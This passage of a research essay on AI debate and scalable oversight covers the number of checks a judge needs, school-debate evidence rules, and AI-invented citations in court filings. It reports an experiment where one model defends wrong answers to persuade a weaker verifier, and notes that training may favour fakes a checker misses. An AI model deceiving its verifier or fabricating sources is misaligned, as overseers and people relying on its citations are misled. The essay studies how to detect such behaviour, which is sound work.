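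This works less well if the debaters agree on what the report contains but disagree about whether to trust it. Alice points out that a respected journal published the trial, and Bob replies that the nurses who counted the falls knew which patients had taken the pill. If both statements are true, the judge can confirm them and still not know how much the nurses' knowledge affected the count. The debaters could cite research on that kind of bias, but they may then disagree about that research too, and might never reach a fact that the judge can look up.

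*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* acknowledges the same limit. Its guarantees apply only to claims that are definitely true or false, not to contested judgements. Checking a retrieved source also does not show that the source is correct.

### How many checks are enough

Where the judge can test the final claim, the number of checks depends on how much the argument relies on each piece of evidence. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, illustrate this with a claim that is true if most published papers in a field are both correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If her overall claim is false, at least one sixth of all the papers must be ones she has wrongly counted as support. Bob can pick a paper at random from those she counted and has at least a

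(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

chance of picking a bad one. This holds whether the field has 90 papers or 9,000, and Bob does not need to know in advance which papers are bad.

If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, one bad paper is enough to reverse the majority, and Bob may have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

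Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, known as fractional block sensitivity. It is 4 when Alice claims two thirds of the papers and 50 when she claims 50 out of 99. An argument that fails if any one of its ten citations is wrong has a ρ of 10. If Alice's argument has *k* levels of claims and sub-claims, one run of the protocol exposes a false answer with probability at least

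1 / ρ^*k*.

With ρ = 4 and two levels, one run has a 1 in 16 chance of exposing the false answer, so 47 runs would give at least a 95% chance. Three levels would require 191 runs. The judge tests one claim at the end of each run.

Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that can only ask for human judgements, and cannot examine how people reach them, needs a number of judgements that grows in proportion to ρ^*k*. The result therefore bounds the number of checks from above and below, but the bounds are low only for shallow arguments that can survive a few errors, and a debater with a true answer may not have such an argument.

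The proof also treats human judgements as correct by definition. In the example, the judge has to decide whether a paper is correct, which may be as contested as the original question. Even if the judge decides well, most published papers can be wrong.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for human mistakes. In its setting, which resembles consultancy, a person accepts the model's claim after enough successful checks and rejects it after any failed one. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check, and *s* the lowest chance that a true claim does. If these stay the same throughout, then after *n* checks

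chance of accepting a false claim ≤ *qⁿ*

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ *sⁿ*.

Adding checks makes a review less likely to accept any claim, true or false. A limit on false acceptance therefore sets the minimum number of checks, and a limit on wrongly rejecting true claims sets the maximum. In one worked example, a false claim passes a correctly performed check 20% of the time, and the reviewer performs each check correctly about 98% of the time. A review of 2 to 11 checks then keeps false acceptance below 10% and false rejection below 20%.

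Sometimes no length satisfies both limits. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, and an organiser tests them one at a time, choosing each at random. If the schedule breaks one requirement and the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly, each check is guaranteed only a 0.9% chance of finding the problem. To reduce the chance of accepting the bad schedule to 5%, the organiser must require it to pass 332 checks. That number rises to 1,663 if the organiser picks a requirement at random in only one round out of five and spends the others following up on the model's answers. If each mistake by the organiser led to rejection, a correct schedule would be very unlikely to pass that many checks.

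The organiser could go through the list once in only 100 checks, but might still make mistakes. An opponent who has found the conflict could point to it, so the organiser would need only one check. This is a strong argument for using opponents when one bad citation is hidden among many good ones.

The guarantees also require known error rates, which nobody has measured for people checking citations. In a test without human reviewers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 decided whether to accept them. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. When Sonnet's instructions added that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9.1%, but the difference could be due to chance.

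Those low rates partly reflect how strict the verifier, Haiku, was. When Sonnet was trying to answer honestly, Haiku accepted only 67% of Sonnet's correct initial answers without a revision. On a harder set of questions, Haiku accepted 32% of false initial answers and 25% of true ones. Neither test used citations or prescribed checks, but the second illustrates that questioning helps little when the verifier cannot evaluate the replies.

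### Evidence rules in competitive debating

School debate rules in the United States combine disclosure, checking by opponents and heavy penalties. The National Speech & Debate Association's *2025-2026 High School Unified Manual* (2026) requires debaters to name the author and year when they introduce evidence. If the opponent or judge asks, they must also provide a full written reference and the original source or a copy of the relevant pages. They may supply the cited page with the pages before and after it, which helps the reader spot a quotation taken out of context.

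Under these rules, a debater who can't produce the source has used "non-existent evidence", even if the source exists. The same applies if the source doesn't contain the cited material, or if the debater paraphrases the source without marking the specific lines. AI debates could apply this rule to paywalled and deleted pages by requiring the debater who cites a page to supply a copy, so the judge would not have to guess what it contained.

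The rules define "distortion" as adding or deleting words in a way that significantly changes the author's conclusion, such as removing "not". Adding words without brackets also counts. Debaters may not shorten a quotation with an ellipsis unless the original has one. A separate rule covers presenting a view as the author's own when the author described it only to refute it, which string matching would miss.

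When a debater formally accuses an opponent of distorting evidence or citing evidence that does not exist, the round stops while the judge examines the evidence. If the judge upholds the accusation, the offender loses the round and faces disqualification from the tournament. A debater who lost for failing to produce a source may avoid disqualification by producing it within 20 minutes, but the loss stands. If the judge rejects the accusation, the accuser loses the round.

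The penalty for a failed accusation discourages frivolous challenges, but not equally for everyone. Let *p* be the chance that the judge upholds an accusation and *w* the accuser's chance of winning if the round continues. Considering only the result of the round, accusing pays when

*p* > *w*.

A debater with a 20% chance of winning gains from an accusation with a 25% chance of success. A debater with an 80% chance of winning should make an accusation only if it is more than 80% sure. In an AI debate, a dishonest side that expects to lose could therefore make weak accusations, while an honest side that expects to win might not report a probable fabrication. A penalty for failed accusations that extends beyond one debate would discourage weak accusations, but it would also make the honest side less willing to report probable fabrications.

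Debaters can avoid this gamble by challenging evidence informally. The round continues, and the judge treats the challenge like any other argument. Informal challenges suit disputes about whether a source is reliable or representative, because the formal violations do not include cherry-picking.

These rules developed for students who have a reputation to protect with coaches, schools and at future tournaments. An AI debater has no comparable reputation unless someone records its citations and uses that record in training or in later debates.

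### Invented citations in court

Courts also have opposing sides, a judge and penalties for false citations, yet invented cases keep appearing in legal filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some cases where AI use was only alleged. The database contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026).

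A barrister's tracker for the UK reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that a database in Canada listed 284 decisions about improper AI use by 4 November, 230 of which involved non-existent rulings.

These counts don't give the share of filings that contain fake citations, and they omit fakes that nobody noticed. Their increase may reflect more AI use, more careful checking, or both. The counts do show that the threat of exposure has not eliminated fake citations, even though a lawyer can look up a case in a legal database more easily than a debater can verify many claims on the open web.

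Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were fabricated citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. A check that only confirmed that each case exists would therefore miss nearly half of these errors.

Charlotin's database has no column for who discovered a fake, but some entries mention it. One entry describes a Georgia bankruptcy case from October 2025 in which the court could not find a case that the debtor had cited. In India, the lawyer for a company's suspended director alleged that most of the Supreme Court judgments cited in a tribunal's order could not be verified. The Supreme Court then asked for a sworn list of the disputed citations. These examples show that both judges and affected parties check citations, but they are too few to show who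 finds most fakes.

Judges and arbitrators can also miss fake citations, or introduce them. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. In May, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in a case where the database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as users of AI. Someone other than the decision-maker therefore needs to check the citations in a decision. In an AI debate, a program could check any source that the judge's explanation relies on.

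Court penalties vary widely. Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers by October 2026, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 a payment of more than one dollar. The median payment was $3,000, and the largest, which includes fee awards, was $110,204. In Canada, 42% of the decisions ended in a warning, 35% had no recorded sanction and 23% ended in a severe sanction. In the deterrence calculation, a debater loses the case whenever a fake is detected, which is a much harsher penalty than courts usually impose.

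Harsher penalties might still have a limited effect, because many filers probably do not know that their citations are fake. People representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries. A penalty cannot deter someone from a deception they are unaware of, although it may persuade them to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one US state's court rules, which now require filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

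Penalising an AI debater for fake citations during training can make it less likely to fabricate them, whether or not the model represents its citation as false. But the penalty acts only on the fakes that the checker detects, so training could also favour fakes that the checker misses.

Courts have sometimes treated people more leniently when they admit a mistake. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a US appeals court imposed a $2,500 penalty on a lawyer and wrote that it would probably have been lighter if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. A debate could let a debater withdraw a bad citation before the verdict for a smaller penalty than an automatic loss. The debater should have to withdraw the claim as well as the reference. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a filing dropped the invented cases but kept the statements of law they had supported, and the court called this a cover-up.
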